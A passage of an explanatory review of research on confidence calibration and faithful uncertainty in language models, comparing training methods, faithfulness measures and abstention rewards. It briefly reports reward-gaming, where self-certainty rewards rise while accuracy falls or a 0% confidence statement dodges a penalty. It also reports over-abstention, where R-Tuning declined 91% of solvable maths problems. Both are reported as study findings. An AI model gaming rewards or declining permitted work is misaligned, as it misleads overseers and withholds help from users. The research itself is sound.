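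| Llama-8B | RLCR | 52.1% | 42.1% | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Llama-8B | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 43.3% | 0.64 | 0.19 |

RL-ARC lowered ECE in all three models and recovered more than half of the mathematics accuracy that Llama had lost with RLCR. AUROC improved only in Qwen3-8B. On the other questions, Qwen2.5-7B's confidence still predicted correctness poorly. Its Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating its average accuracy.

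Most of the improvement in ECE came from the penalty for wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE on the other sets was 0.15 with that penalty alone and 0.21 with the penalty for right answers alone, compared with 0.20 for RLCR. If the only extra penalty is for wrong answers, the model can avoid it by always stating 0% confidence in its reasoning. The lower ECE may therefore come from general caution as much as from real doubts about particular steps.

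Lee and Lee also report that RL-ARC brought confidence in the reasoning closer to its actual quality and reduced shallow reasoning. They acknowledge that the language model they used to judge this quality made errors. Confidence expressed during reasoning isn't enough by itself for good calibration either. A competing method that combined such statements into one score had an ECE of 0.31 on the other sets with Qwen3-8B, worse than RLCR's 0.22.

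### How the repairs compare

All the repairs need answers that a program or another model can grade. The table compares each repair with a baseline from the same study, except for DCPO's last entry, which comes from a test by Wang and colleagues.

| Method | Signal for confidence | Labels and access needed | Accuracy in the training subject | ECE on other kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
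| DCPO | Own result blended with the group's share | Marked answers | 60.8% (RLVR 60.4%) | 0.32 (RLCR 0.31) |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | Same blend over 50 attempts, then own result | Marked answers | 67.2% (RLCR 65.3%) | 0.18 (RLCR 0.31) |
| Self-distillation, from the pretrained model | Probe on hidden states | Marked answers and hidden states | 74.9% (original model 72.9%) | 0.11 (original model 0.54) |
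| CALIBER, 7 billion | Group's share before thinking, own result after | Marked answers | 78.0% (RLCR 78.6%) | 0.16 (RLCR 0.29) |
| RL-ARC, Qwen3-8B | Own result and stated confidence in the reasoning | Marked answers | 66.1% (RLCR 66.0%) | 0.17 (RLCR 0.22) |

The last column can't be used to rank the methods. Self-distillation was trained on trivia and tested on other factual questions, while the other methods were trained on mathematics and tested on subjects that have much less in common with it. Self-distillation's baseline also had no calibration training, so its drop from 0.54 isn't comparable with the other methods' improvements over RLCR. The CalibSFT and RL-ARC results both come from Qwen3-8B, but the two teams used different training problems and test questions, and CALIBER used another model. RLCR's ECE varied more across these three comparisons, from 0.22 to 0.31, than ECE varied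 among the three repairs.

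## Does stated confidence reflect what the model knows?

Calibration training compares a model's stated confidence with whether its answers are right, but not with the model's internal certainty. Stated confidence is faithful if it matches that certainty, whether or not the answer is right. Researchers often estimate the certainty by having the model answer the same question several times and measuring how often the answers agree.

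Suppose a model answers 100 questions several times each. On 50 of them it gives the same answer every time, and 35 of those answers are right. On the other 50 it gives its most common answer in half of the attempts, and 25 of those answers are right. The table shows three ways it could state its confidence.

| Stated confidence | Calibrated? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on all 100 answers | Yes | No, 40 points too low on the first 50 and 10 too high on the rest |
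| 100% on the first 50, 50% on the rest | No, 30 points too high on the first 50 | Yes |
| 70% on the first 50, 50% on the rest | Yes | No, 30 points too low on the first 50 |

This model can't be both calibrated and faithful, because it is completely certain of 50 answers and only 35 of them are right. If it is faithful, it states the other 15, which it gets wrong every time, with full confidence. It could be calibrated by stating all 50 at 60% or 70% confidence, but an overseer still couldn't tell which are wrong.

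Researchers can test whether a model's stated confidence is faithful, meaning that it matches the model's internal confidence, without knowing the right answers. But calibration requires an outside source of truth that the model can't compute for itself, as *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) notes. Yona and colleagues (2026) argue that this difference makes faithful confidence the more achievable goal. A model would only have to detect that its internal confidence is 0.6 and say so, without knowing whether 0.6 is the true chance of being right.

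### Measuring faithful confidence

The standard measure comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They score a response as

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

where the average is over the claims in the response. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give to a claim, judging only from the wording. Internal confidence is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that don't contradict the claim. If a model flatly states that Barack Obama was born in 1961, and 8 of the 20 further answers give other years, its decisiveness is 1, its internal confidence is 0.6, and its faithfulness is 0.6.

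A plain average of these scores would favor models that are usually certain, since a model that never hedges would get a score equal to its average internal confidence. The researchers therefore sort the answers into ten ranges of internal confidence and weight each range equally, so a model that never hedges scores about 0.5.

The study tested five models from OpenAI and Google, none of them a reasoning model, on questions about obscure subjects and on real search queries. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt asked them to hedge when unsure, the best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on the obscure questions. Adding examples of good hedging to the prompt lowered that score to 0.53 but raised GPT-4's score from 0.58 to 0.63. Even in the best cases, the hedges were only weakly correlated with internal confidence.

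In 2026, Yona and colleagues reported that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. They cite no newer test for that range, which is almost the same as the range in the 2024 results, so it may not describe recent reasoning models. They also interpret 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its internal confidence. That is true of a model that never hedges, but other kinds of unrelated wording score higher. If a model words every claim with the same decisiveness *d*, its score is

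1 − (*d*² + (1 − *d*)²) / 2

which is 0.5 when *d* is 1, but 0.71 when *d* is 0.7 and 0.75 when *d* is 0.5. A model that says "perhaps" before everything could therefore outscore every model in the 2024 tests. A score of 0.7 doesn't show that a model hedges in the right places, and the correlation between hedging and internal confidence is a better guide.

### Hedging in reasoning traces

A long trace contains many claims, and the model's certainty can change from one to the next. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, therefore score each step of the trace separately and average the results. A language model rates the decisiveness of each step from its wording. They then estimate the model's internal confidence in three ways:

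- The first combines the token probabilities in a step with the confidence carried over from earlier steps, and uses hidden states to decide how much each token counts.
- The second measures how strongly the model favors a few possible next tokens.
- The third restarts the model from the text before a step, generates ten continuations, and counts how many are consistent with the original step.

With repeated sampling, two complete traces for the same question may take different routes, so their steps don't line up. The third method solves this by restarting from the same text, which keeps everything before the step fixed. Restarting takes a lot of compute, so the researchers test at most 20 steps in each trace.

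They tested seven models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, legal reasoning, multi-step puzzles and the expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the reasoning models' scores were between 0.64 and 0.78. These can't be compared with the 2024 scores, because the new measure averages only over the range of internal confidence that a model uses. If that range were 0.6 to 0.9, a model that never hedged would score 0.75.

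The rank correlations between decisiveness and internal confidence are more informative. Across steps, the correlation was 0.45 when internal confidence was measured from next-token probabilities, 0.21 from hidden states, and 0.16 from continuations. How faithful a model's wording seems therefore depends heavily on how researchers define internal confidence. The highest figure may overstate faithfulness. Gani and colleagues point out that next-token probabilities follow the surface form of the text, so hedging words could affect them directly.

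Learning to reason made models sound less certain without making them much less certain internally. The researchers compared two ordinary models with versions of them that other researchers had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. The results below are for graduate-level questions, and the faithfulness score is based on the hidden-state measure.

| Version | Decisiveness | Internal confidence, hidden states | Internal confidence, next tokens | Faithfulness |
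|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Llama trained on reasoning traces | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen trained on reasoning traces | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

The trained models questioned and corrected themselves far more in their writing, but next-token confidence fell only in Qwen, and by much less than its decisiveness did. Ordinary Qwen's high score is also less impressive than it looks, because it hardly ever hedged and happened to be highly confident.

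This can be consistent with Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning models express their confidence better, because the two teams measured different things. Yoon and colleagues compared models' final stated confidence with whether their answers were correct, and found that this confidence became less accurate when they removed the doubts from the trace. A model can learn to express doubt from another model's traces, and those doubts can improve its final confidence estimate even if they don't match its certainty at each step.

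Two of the usual remedies had little or uneven effect. Prompts that had made ordinary models more faithful barely changed the reasoning models' average faithfulness scores, though they improved accuracy. Training Qwen3-8B to imitate a stronger model's traces made it more faithful than its standard reasoning version, with a faithfulness score of 0.79 against 0.55 on Humanity's Last Exam, but partly by making it sound more confident.

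Faithful wording would not expose errors that a model makes consistently. If all ten continuations repeat the same mistake, the model's internal confidence in that step is 1, and it gets a perfect score for stating the mistake without hedging. On Humanity's Last Exam, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces got 6% of the answers right, yet on average 65% of its continuations agreed with the original step. This shows that a model can have fairly high internal confidence in its reasoning on questions it nearly always gets wrong. It doesn't mean that 65% of the model's errors were consistent, because many steps on the way to a wrong answer are correct.

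### Does the number track correctness or commitment?

A model's numerical confidence may also depend on something other than its chance of being right. Kumaran tested this in two stages. In the first, a model answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing there would be a second stage. In the second, it saw its answer again, along with its trace if it was a reasoning model, and chose whether to give that answer to an imaginary user or say "I don't know".

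He then calculated two AUROCs for the same confidence ratings. One measured how well they separated right answers from wrong ones, and the other how well they separated answers the model kept from answers it withdrew. Four reasoning models took four tests each, and in 15 of the 16 combinations the ratings predicted whether the model kept an answer better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. The median difference was 0.16, which is large for AUROC. Token probabilities showed no such difference on average.

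This difference alone doesn't show that the ratings contain anything besides an estimate of correctness. If a model withdraws every answer rated below some threshold, its ratings predict its decisions perfectly, however well they predict correctness. So Kumaran took the ratings of four models that answered without reasoning and removed the part that token probabilities could explain. What remained still predicted the models' decisions, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. The same test is harder to interpret for reasoning models, because their token probabilities are a poor measure of the evidence for an answer.

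Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer, which is partly independent of whether the answer is right. But a misjudgement could produce the same result. A model that overrates its knowledge of rivers will give its answers about them high confidence and later choose to keep them. The misjudgement will therefore predict which answers the model keeps, but not which are right. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence. If the models have such an estimate, their stated confidence reflects it fairly faithfully, and the error is in the internal estimate.

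Measurements inside two of Google's models, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, fit either explanation. Just after Gemma 4 answered, and before it saw the second question, a probe on its hidden state predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether it would keep its answer. A probe for correctness at the same point reached only 0.66. Before the model answered, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of this information appeared along with the answer. Kumaran also took the direction in Gemma 4's hidden state associated with low stated confidence and removed what it shared with token probabilities. When he shifted the hidden state in the remaining direction, the model withdrew more answers. Something linked to stated confidence therefore influences the decision, though he ran this experiment on only one model, with reasoning switched off.

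The ratings still carry some information about correctness. In all 16 combinations, the reasoning models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points. But if a model stands by a wrong answer, it will probably also state high confidence in it. An overseer who asks "Are you sure enough to give this to a user?" will mostly get the first confidence rating again, so the reply adds little independent support.

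### Errors that a model makes every time

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. They used ten small open-weight models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model predicted its accuracy before answering, and the researchers read the prediction from a probe trained along with the model. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model assigned to the correct option.

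They compared the predictions with accuracy and with consistency, which they define as

consistency = 1 − *H* / ln *M*

where *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities, −Σ *p* ln *p*. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it always chooses the same one. Suppose there are four options and the model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88. A good predictor of accuracy would give this question a very low number, while a predictor that relied on consistency would give it a high one.

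After training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.73 on new topics, compared with 0.04 for the numbers that the untrained models had stated in words, though some of this improvement may come from using a probe. But on science and medicine, the predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model badly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level expected from guessing, even though its true accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

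Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlating at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The arithmetic test problems were of a new type but similar to the training problems, whereas a medical test might cover ophthalmology after training that left it out. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy in science and medicine, their predictions again tracked consistency. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the predictions tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less like the training data.

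Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learn two separate skills. The first, detecting how concentrated their own answers are, works on any subject and develops early in training. The second is remembering how well they did on particular kinds of question, much as an outside observer could. Only the second skill can reveal a consistent error, because a model's answers can be as concentrated around a false belief as around a true one.

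The models in this experiment were small and answered without reasoning. A reasoning model might find its mistake while working through a problem. Even so, the results suggest that training on marked answers from one subject may teach a model which of its firm, consistent answers in that subject are wrong, but that this knowledge probably won't carry over to other subjects.

Consistent errors also seem to be fairly common. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and then sampled three more answers to each. All three extra answers agreed with the wrong one in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Yet stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement did, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 against 0.77 and 0.79. This suggests that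 stated confidence reflects more than consistency. But the models made only 17 errors in total, and three extra answers measure agreement very coarsely.

### The wording of the trace

If confidence depends on how a reasoning trace is phrased, it could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the answer. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) looked for phrases that predict a model's confidence. They tested six reasoning models and three ordinary ones on 21,500 multiple-choice questions, and measured token-level confidence by appending "So, the answer is" to each trace and reading the probability of the chosen option.

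Some phrases that sound doubtful accompanied high confidence. In a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, "maybe", "perhaps" and "hmm" near a mention of the options predicted higher token-level confidence, while "double check" and "make mistake" predicted lower confidence. A person who took "perhaps" to signal uncertainty would often have misjudged the model's confidence.

To test whether the phrases cause the confidence rather than just correlate with it, the researchers told each model to avoid the five phrases most strongly associated with high confidence. As a check, they also told it to use them.

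| Model | Usual ECE | ECE, phrases avoided | ECE, phrases used | Usual accuracy | Accuracy, phrases avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 | 75.9% | 82.6% |
| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 | 51.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-oss | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 78.3% | 79.5% |
| Llama trained on R1's traces | 0.245 | 0.079 | 0.267 | 62.0% | 25.1% |
| Phi-4 mini (ordinary) | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.132 | 66.0% | 65.4% |

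Avoiding the phrases lowered ECE in seven of the nine models, but using them also lowered it in five. For Qwen3 and Phi-4 mini, the opposite instructions had almost the same effect on ECE, so the particular phrases can't explain most of the change. According to the abstract, the method also works without loss of performance, but accuracy fell in four models. The Llama model's accuracy dropped to about chance, so its low ECE is worthless. Nemotron fits the researchers' explanation best, since avoiding the phrases helped it and using them made little difference.

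There is better evidence that wording affects the confidence a model states. Yoon and colleagues, for example, tested the effect of removing "maybe" and similar words from traces. The wording of the request also matters. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask for confidence in the same fixed answers, the stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average, and it crossed an 80% threshold for 4% to 9% of the answers.

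None of this helps with an error that a model makes consistently. Rewording the trace or the prompt may lower the model's confidence in the error, but it adds no information about whether the answer is right. It could just as easily lower its confidence in a correct answer it had reasoned about in the same way.

### What calibration training changes inside the model

A model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct, even if the network contains a better one. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state its confidence on factual questions, using a reward equivalent to RLCR's. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

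To see where the confidence number comes from, the researchers used a logit lens, which converts the hidden state at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if it were the last layer. This shows which digit the model favors at that stage. Before training, the model ended up favoring high digits whether the answer was right or wrong. After training, the late layers shifted the prediction towards low digits for wrong answers, and the hidden states were ordered more clearly from low to high confidence.

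Guo and colleagues argue that the model already had a weak confidence signal and that training taught it to express that signal. Their evidence is that training changed the probabilities of the confidence digits but hardly affected the reasoning. The overall arrangement of the hidden states at the confidence digit also changed little. Its similarity before and after training was close to 1, which means identical, in every layer. This comparison could miss a small change that matters, but it can detect some effects of training. When the researchers trained the model to flag doubtful steps during its reasoning, the similarity fell steadily in the late layers.

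Xi and colleagues' probes strengthen the case for an existing signal, since they found well-calibrated confidence in reasoning models without any calibration training.

Before training, the model stated more than 70% confidence in 88.6% of its wrong answers. After training, it did so in 3.9%. Much of that drop came from a general fall in confidence, from an average of about 87% to about 40%. A model that stated 40% every time would have had no errors above 70%, but its Brier score would have been about 0.23. The trained model's score was 0.166, which is better, so it had also improved at separating right answers from wrong ones.

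These results don't show that training exposed the errors the model makes every time, because the researchers didn't separate those from errors it makes only sometimes. If the existing signal mostly reflects how consistently the model answers, as Yax and colleagues' results suggest for unfamiliar subjects, sharpening it will mainly lower confidence in the occasional errors. Xi and colleagues came closest to testing this. On questions where a model kept choosing the same wrong option, self-distillation lowered its confidence but left it far too high.

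## Does calibrated confidence make the answers better aligned?

Calibrated confidence makes a model more honest about its uncertainty. It can also make answers more accurate, mainly when a system uses the confidence to choose among several attempts. There is much less evidence that it makes answers safer or closer to what people want.

Models trained with RLCR usually get about as many answers right as models trained with RLVR, so any gain in correctness has to come from using the confidence they state.

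### Weighting votes by confidence

One way to use confidence is to have a model attempt a question several times and take a vote, weighting each attempt by its stated confidence. If a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times, for example, the vote selects the answer whose attempts have the highest total confidence.

| Answer | Attempts | Stated confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.1 |
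| 15 | 3 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An ordinary majority vote would give 12, and taking the most confident attempt would give 20. The weighted vote gives 15, which three attempts reached with fairly high confidence.

Damani and colleagues tested this with the RLCR model they had trained on HotpotQA, averaging accuracy over seven sets of questions. The weighted vote was more accurate than both the majority vote and the most confident attempt. It also beat two methods that used the average probability of a response's tokens, either to pick one response or to weight the votes. Because all these comparisons used the RLCR model, they show that its stated confidence adds information to the votes, but not how much more accurate it would be than an RLVR model that used ordinary majority voting.

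Weighting only helps if confidence differs enough between attempts at the same question. If the model above had assigned 0.95 to every attempt, 12 would have won. It would also have won if the model had assigned 0.91 to each 12, 0.97 to each 15 and 0.99 to the 20, because the totals would have been 3.64, 2.91 and 0.99. These confidences rank the three answers in the same order as the table does, but they differ too little to outweigh one extra vote. Overconfident models usually assign confidences like these, so calibration can matter here even when discrimination is good.

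The RLCR model's confidence varied between separate attempts at a question. It varied less when the model analysed the same answer repeatedly, and averaging the confidence from several of these analyses improved the Brier score only modestly.

A weighted vote can't correct an error that appears in every attempt. It may also add little if confidence mostly reflects the question's difficulty, which is the same for every attempt. This could be why selecting answers with Xi and colleagues' probe worked only about as well as a majority vote.

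### Practice at judging answers

Learning to judge answers might also make a model better at producing them. Yeom and colleagues tested this with a training method called EPICAR. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program marks the attempts. The model then learns to imitate its correct solutions and to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether each attempt is correct. The researchers repeated this cycle three times on competition mathematics and compared the results with STaR, an older method that trains only on the correct solutions.

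The table shows accuracy on the competition problems and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the models did not train on.

| Model | Competition accuracy, STaR | EPICAR | GSM8K accuracy, STaR | EPICAR | GSM8K ECE, STaR | EPICAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 0.840 | 0.922 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.4% | 8.6% | 17.1% | 21.5% | 0.284 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.5% | 14.4% | 32.2% | 37.5% | 0.338 | 0.223 |
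| Qwen-3-1.7B | 38.2% | 42.3% | 78.5% | 79.3% | 0.541 | 0.671 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 43.2% | 43.5% | 86.1% | 88.3% | 0.099 | 0.132 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 49.5% | 49.8% | 88.0% | 89.5% | 0.215 | 0.364 |

EPICAR was more accurate in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though often by less than a point. It also scored higher than STaR on a programming test, by 1.6 points with Llama-3-8B and 0.8 with Qwen-3-8B.

Better calibration doesn't explain the gains on GSM8K, because four of the six models were worse calibrated there after EPICAR than after STaR. Qwen-3-8B got 89.5% of the problems right, so its ECE of 0.364 must come mainly from underconfidence. But AUROC improved in all six models, which suggests they got better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. EPICAR also trains on more examples than STaR, since it adds the judging exercises to the correct solutions, and the extra training may account for some of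 the difference.

The gains don't always hold when the model reasons differently. With examples of longer, self-checking reasoning in the prompt, the untrained Qwen-3-8B rose from 45.9% to 55.2% on the competition problems, close to the EPICAR version's 55.6%. With the same examples, Qwen-3-4B scored 55.8% after STaR but only 41.1% after EPICAR.

Yeom and colleagues also used the trained model's confidence to weight votes among its attempts at a problem. On 500 competition problems, an 8-billion-parameter EPICAR model with ten weighted attempts did at least as well as the STaR version with thirty attempts. That would cut the compute needed to answer by about two-thirds. They report mixed results for smaller models.

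### Ranking traces by confidence

EPICAR needs a program that can mark answers. van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, propose a method that doesn't. It is called RLSF, and it uses the model's token-level confidence to decide which of its own traces it should imitate:

1. The model takes the ten most probable first tokens of its response and continues from each one, always choosing the most probable next token. This produces ten traces.
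2. The researchers add "So the answer is" to the end of each trace. The model repeats its answer, which lets them find the answer within the trace.
3. For each token of the answer, they subtract the probability of the second-likeliest token from that of the likeliest. The average of these gaps is the confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 give a gap of 0.85, while 0.4 and 0.35 give only 0.05.
4. They rank the ten traces and treat a more confident trace as preferable to a less confident one.
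5. They train the model on these preferences. One version first trains a reward model to predict them and then uses the PPO algorithm. The other uses DPO, which needs no reward model.

Nobody checks whether the preferred answer is right. The method assumes that a model tends to be more confident when it has reasoned well.

The researchers tested RLSF on arithmetic word problems (GSM8K and MultiArith), elementary science (ARC Easy) and common-sense questions. The Qwen model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, while Gemma 2 and Phi-2 are small ordinary models. ECE here is calculated from the model's confidence in the answer's tokens, not from a confidence number in its output.

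| Model and test | Accuracy before | PPO | DPO | ECE before | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 53.7% | 58.6% | 50.7% | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.382 |
| Qwen, MultiArith | 79.4% | 78.1% | 71.6% | 0.208 | 0.184 | 0.251 |
| Gemma, GSM8K | 85.6% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.174 |
| Gemma, MultiArith | 98.1% | 98.8% | 96.1% | 0.074 | 0.078 | 0.105 |
| Gemma, ARC Easy | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 0.161 | 0.051 | 0.188 |
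| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5% | 61.1% | 59.8% | 0.251 | 0.196 | 0.309 |

The PPO version improved accuracy by several points on three of the six tests. It was about as accurate as the untrained models were when they generated ten traces and chose the most confident answer, which takes ten times as much computation per question. The DPO version was less accurate than the untrained model on all four arithmetic tests and had a worse ECE on five of the six tests.

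Calibration improved clearly in only two of the PPO results, for different reasons. Gemma got 97% of the science questions right, so it can't have been overconfident by more than 3 points, and its ECE of 0.161 must have come mostly from underconfidence. Training that favours confident answers would help correct that. Phi-2 was probably overconfident both before and after training. If so, its average confidence hardly changed, from about 80% to 81%, and its ECE fell because its accuracy rose.

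Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 5 points, but its ECE fell by less than 1. If the model was overconfident on nearly all its answers, its average confidence rose from about 97% to almost 100%. It solved more problems, but its confidence was no more useful for identifying wrong answers. Qwen's scores are surprisingly low for a reasoning model, since the much smaller Gemma got 86% right on the same problems. Some of Qwen's gain could therefore come from writing its answers in a form the marking program recognised.

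### Why rewarding confidence is different from rewarding calibration

RLSF rewards a model for being confident, whereas RLCR rewards it for confidence that matches its accuracy. High confidence in a wrong answer therefore lowers the reward under RLCR, but would raise it if the reward depended on confidence alone.

Training on confidence alone can still improve accuracy, at least for a while. Suppose a model splits its attempts at each of ten questions between two answers, giving one 60% of the time and the other 40%. The more common answer is right on seven questions, and the less common one is right on the other three. The model's accuracy is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%, and the average probability of the answers it gives is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, so it is well calibrated overall. If training makes it give the more common answer every time, its accuracy rises to 70% but its confidence rises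 to 100%, so it is overconfident by 30 points. It also never gets the other three questions right. A majority vote over the original model's attempts would also have reached 70%, without any training.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a result of this kind for training that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. If the majority answer has probability *p*, each round of training pushes it towards

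*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

where *k* is greater than 1 and depends on how far training lets the model move from its earlier behaviour. With *k* = 2, a probability of 0.6 would become 0.75, then 0.86, then 0.92. In practice each round moves only part of the way, but the probability still approaches 1. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so an error grows as fast as a correct answer would. He and colleagues argue that other rewards based on a model's own certainty sharpen its initial preferences in a similar way.

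Early results with such rewards were encouraging. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, whose only reward is self-certainty, which is how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread over its vocabulary, averaged over the response. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) introduced RENT, which rewards the model for low entropy, meaning that it concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. The paper reports better results on mathematics and science with models from three families. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found that internal rewards could match or beat RLVR early in the training of pretrained models, but that they did little for models that had already learned to follow instructions.

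The gains don't last. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with five such rewards. Rewarding agreement with the majority at first worked as well as rewarding correct answers, but accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they could find, this happened after about 1,000 steps. The other rewards caused different problems. One based on the probability of the whole response favoured very short responses, because every extra token lowers that probability. The two based on average entropy led the model to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict.

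The researchers also trained the model on each of 25 mathematics problems separately. On 22 of them, the model only became more certain of the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. On two problems a wrong answer became right, and on one a right answer became wrong. Training on confidence therefore did little to correct errors on the problem itself. Yet training on six problems where the most confident attempt was usually wrong still corrected the model's answers to two other problems. The model had also learned to solve those two when it trained on them directly, so it may already have been close to the right answers.

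*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), a later paper, also reports that Intuitor's reward can increase while accuracy doesn't. In one example, self-certainty rose from 93.7 with the best version of the model to 101.6 with the final one, and the model gave a wrong answer despite repeated checking in its trace. *Two is better than one* (2026) attributes collapse mainly to an uncontrolled drop in entropy, and combines two internal rewards to limit that drop.

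He and colleagues classify RLSF with these methods but did not include it among the five they tested. RLSF may be less likely to collapse, because it ranks traces from a fixed copy of the model rather than updating the ranking as the model grows more confident. van Niekerk and colleagues suggest repeating the process with each newly trained model, which would remove some of that protection. They acknowledge that RLSF may reinforce confident errors that come from gaps in the model's knowledge. They also warn that repeatedly training a model on its own confidence could make it drift from what people intend and produce confident but sycophantic reasoning, meaning reasoning that fits what users want to hear.

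### What honest abstention costs

A model can also be honest about its uncertainty by declining to answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to do this with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, its expected reward for answering is 2*p* − 1. As in the tests that Kalai and colleagues proposed, it should answer only if this exceeds the reward for abstaining, which here means when *p* is above one half. Training therefore favours abstaining on a question when the model's wrong attempts at it outnumber its right ones.

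Wei and colleagues trained two models on factual questions and tested them on four sets, with and without documents that might contain the answer. The table compares TruthRL with the same training using a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

| Model | Right, ordinary reward | Right, TruthRL | Wrong, ordinary reward | Wrong, TruthRL | Abstained, TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
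| Llama-3.1-8B with documents | 52.2% | 44.4% | 47.7% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B without | 36.7% | 31.0% | 63.3% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with documents | 47.9% | 37.6% | 50.1% | 14.6% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without | 28.6% | 18.6% | 70.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Training with TruthRL lost between 6 and 10 right answers per hundred questions and avoided between 29 and 58 wrong ones. When given documents, Llama trained this way was right on 70% of the questions it answered, compared with 52% under the ordinary reward. Whether that is worth the lost answers depends on how much harm an error does. A student looking for ideas might prefer the model that always answers, while a pharmacist checking a dose probably would not.

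The researchers could change this balance by adjusting the reward for abstaining. They tried three reward values with Llama on CRAG, the question set they used for training, with documents available.

| Reward for abstaining | Answers if chance of being right is above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

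Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers and only 1.1 right ones per hundred questions. Raising it again removed 3.6 wrong answers and 6.1 right ones. The second column gives the best strategy for each reward, not the model's measured behavior.

Abstention is only honest if the model abstains on the right questions, and there is some evidence that TruthRL did. On a set of hard questions that almost none of the compared methods could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time. On school mathematics, which Llama already did well, it abstained on 2.7% of the problems, and accuracy rose slightly with training, from 83.0% to 84.6%. A supervised method called R-Tuning did far worse. It teaches a model to say "I don't know" to training questions it failed in all of 256 attempts. After that training, Llama declined 91.3% of the mathematics problems and solved 2.4%.

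Abstention gives the user less information than a confidence number does. A model trained with TruthRL can be expected to withhold an answer that has a 45% chance of being right, even from a user who wants to see and check it. Damani and colleagues found in their abstention experiment that learning when to abstain doesn't teach a model to give confidence numbers. They also suggest that a model that learns to abstain on hard questions early in training may stop attempting them, and so never learn to solve them.

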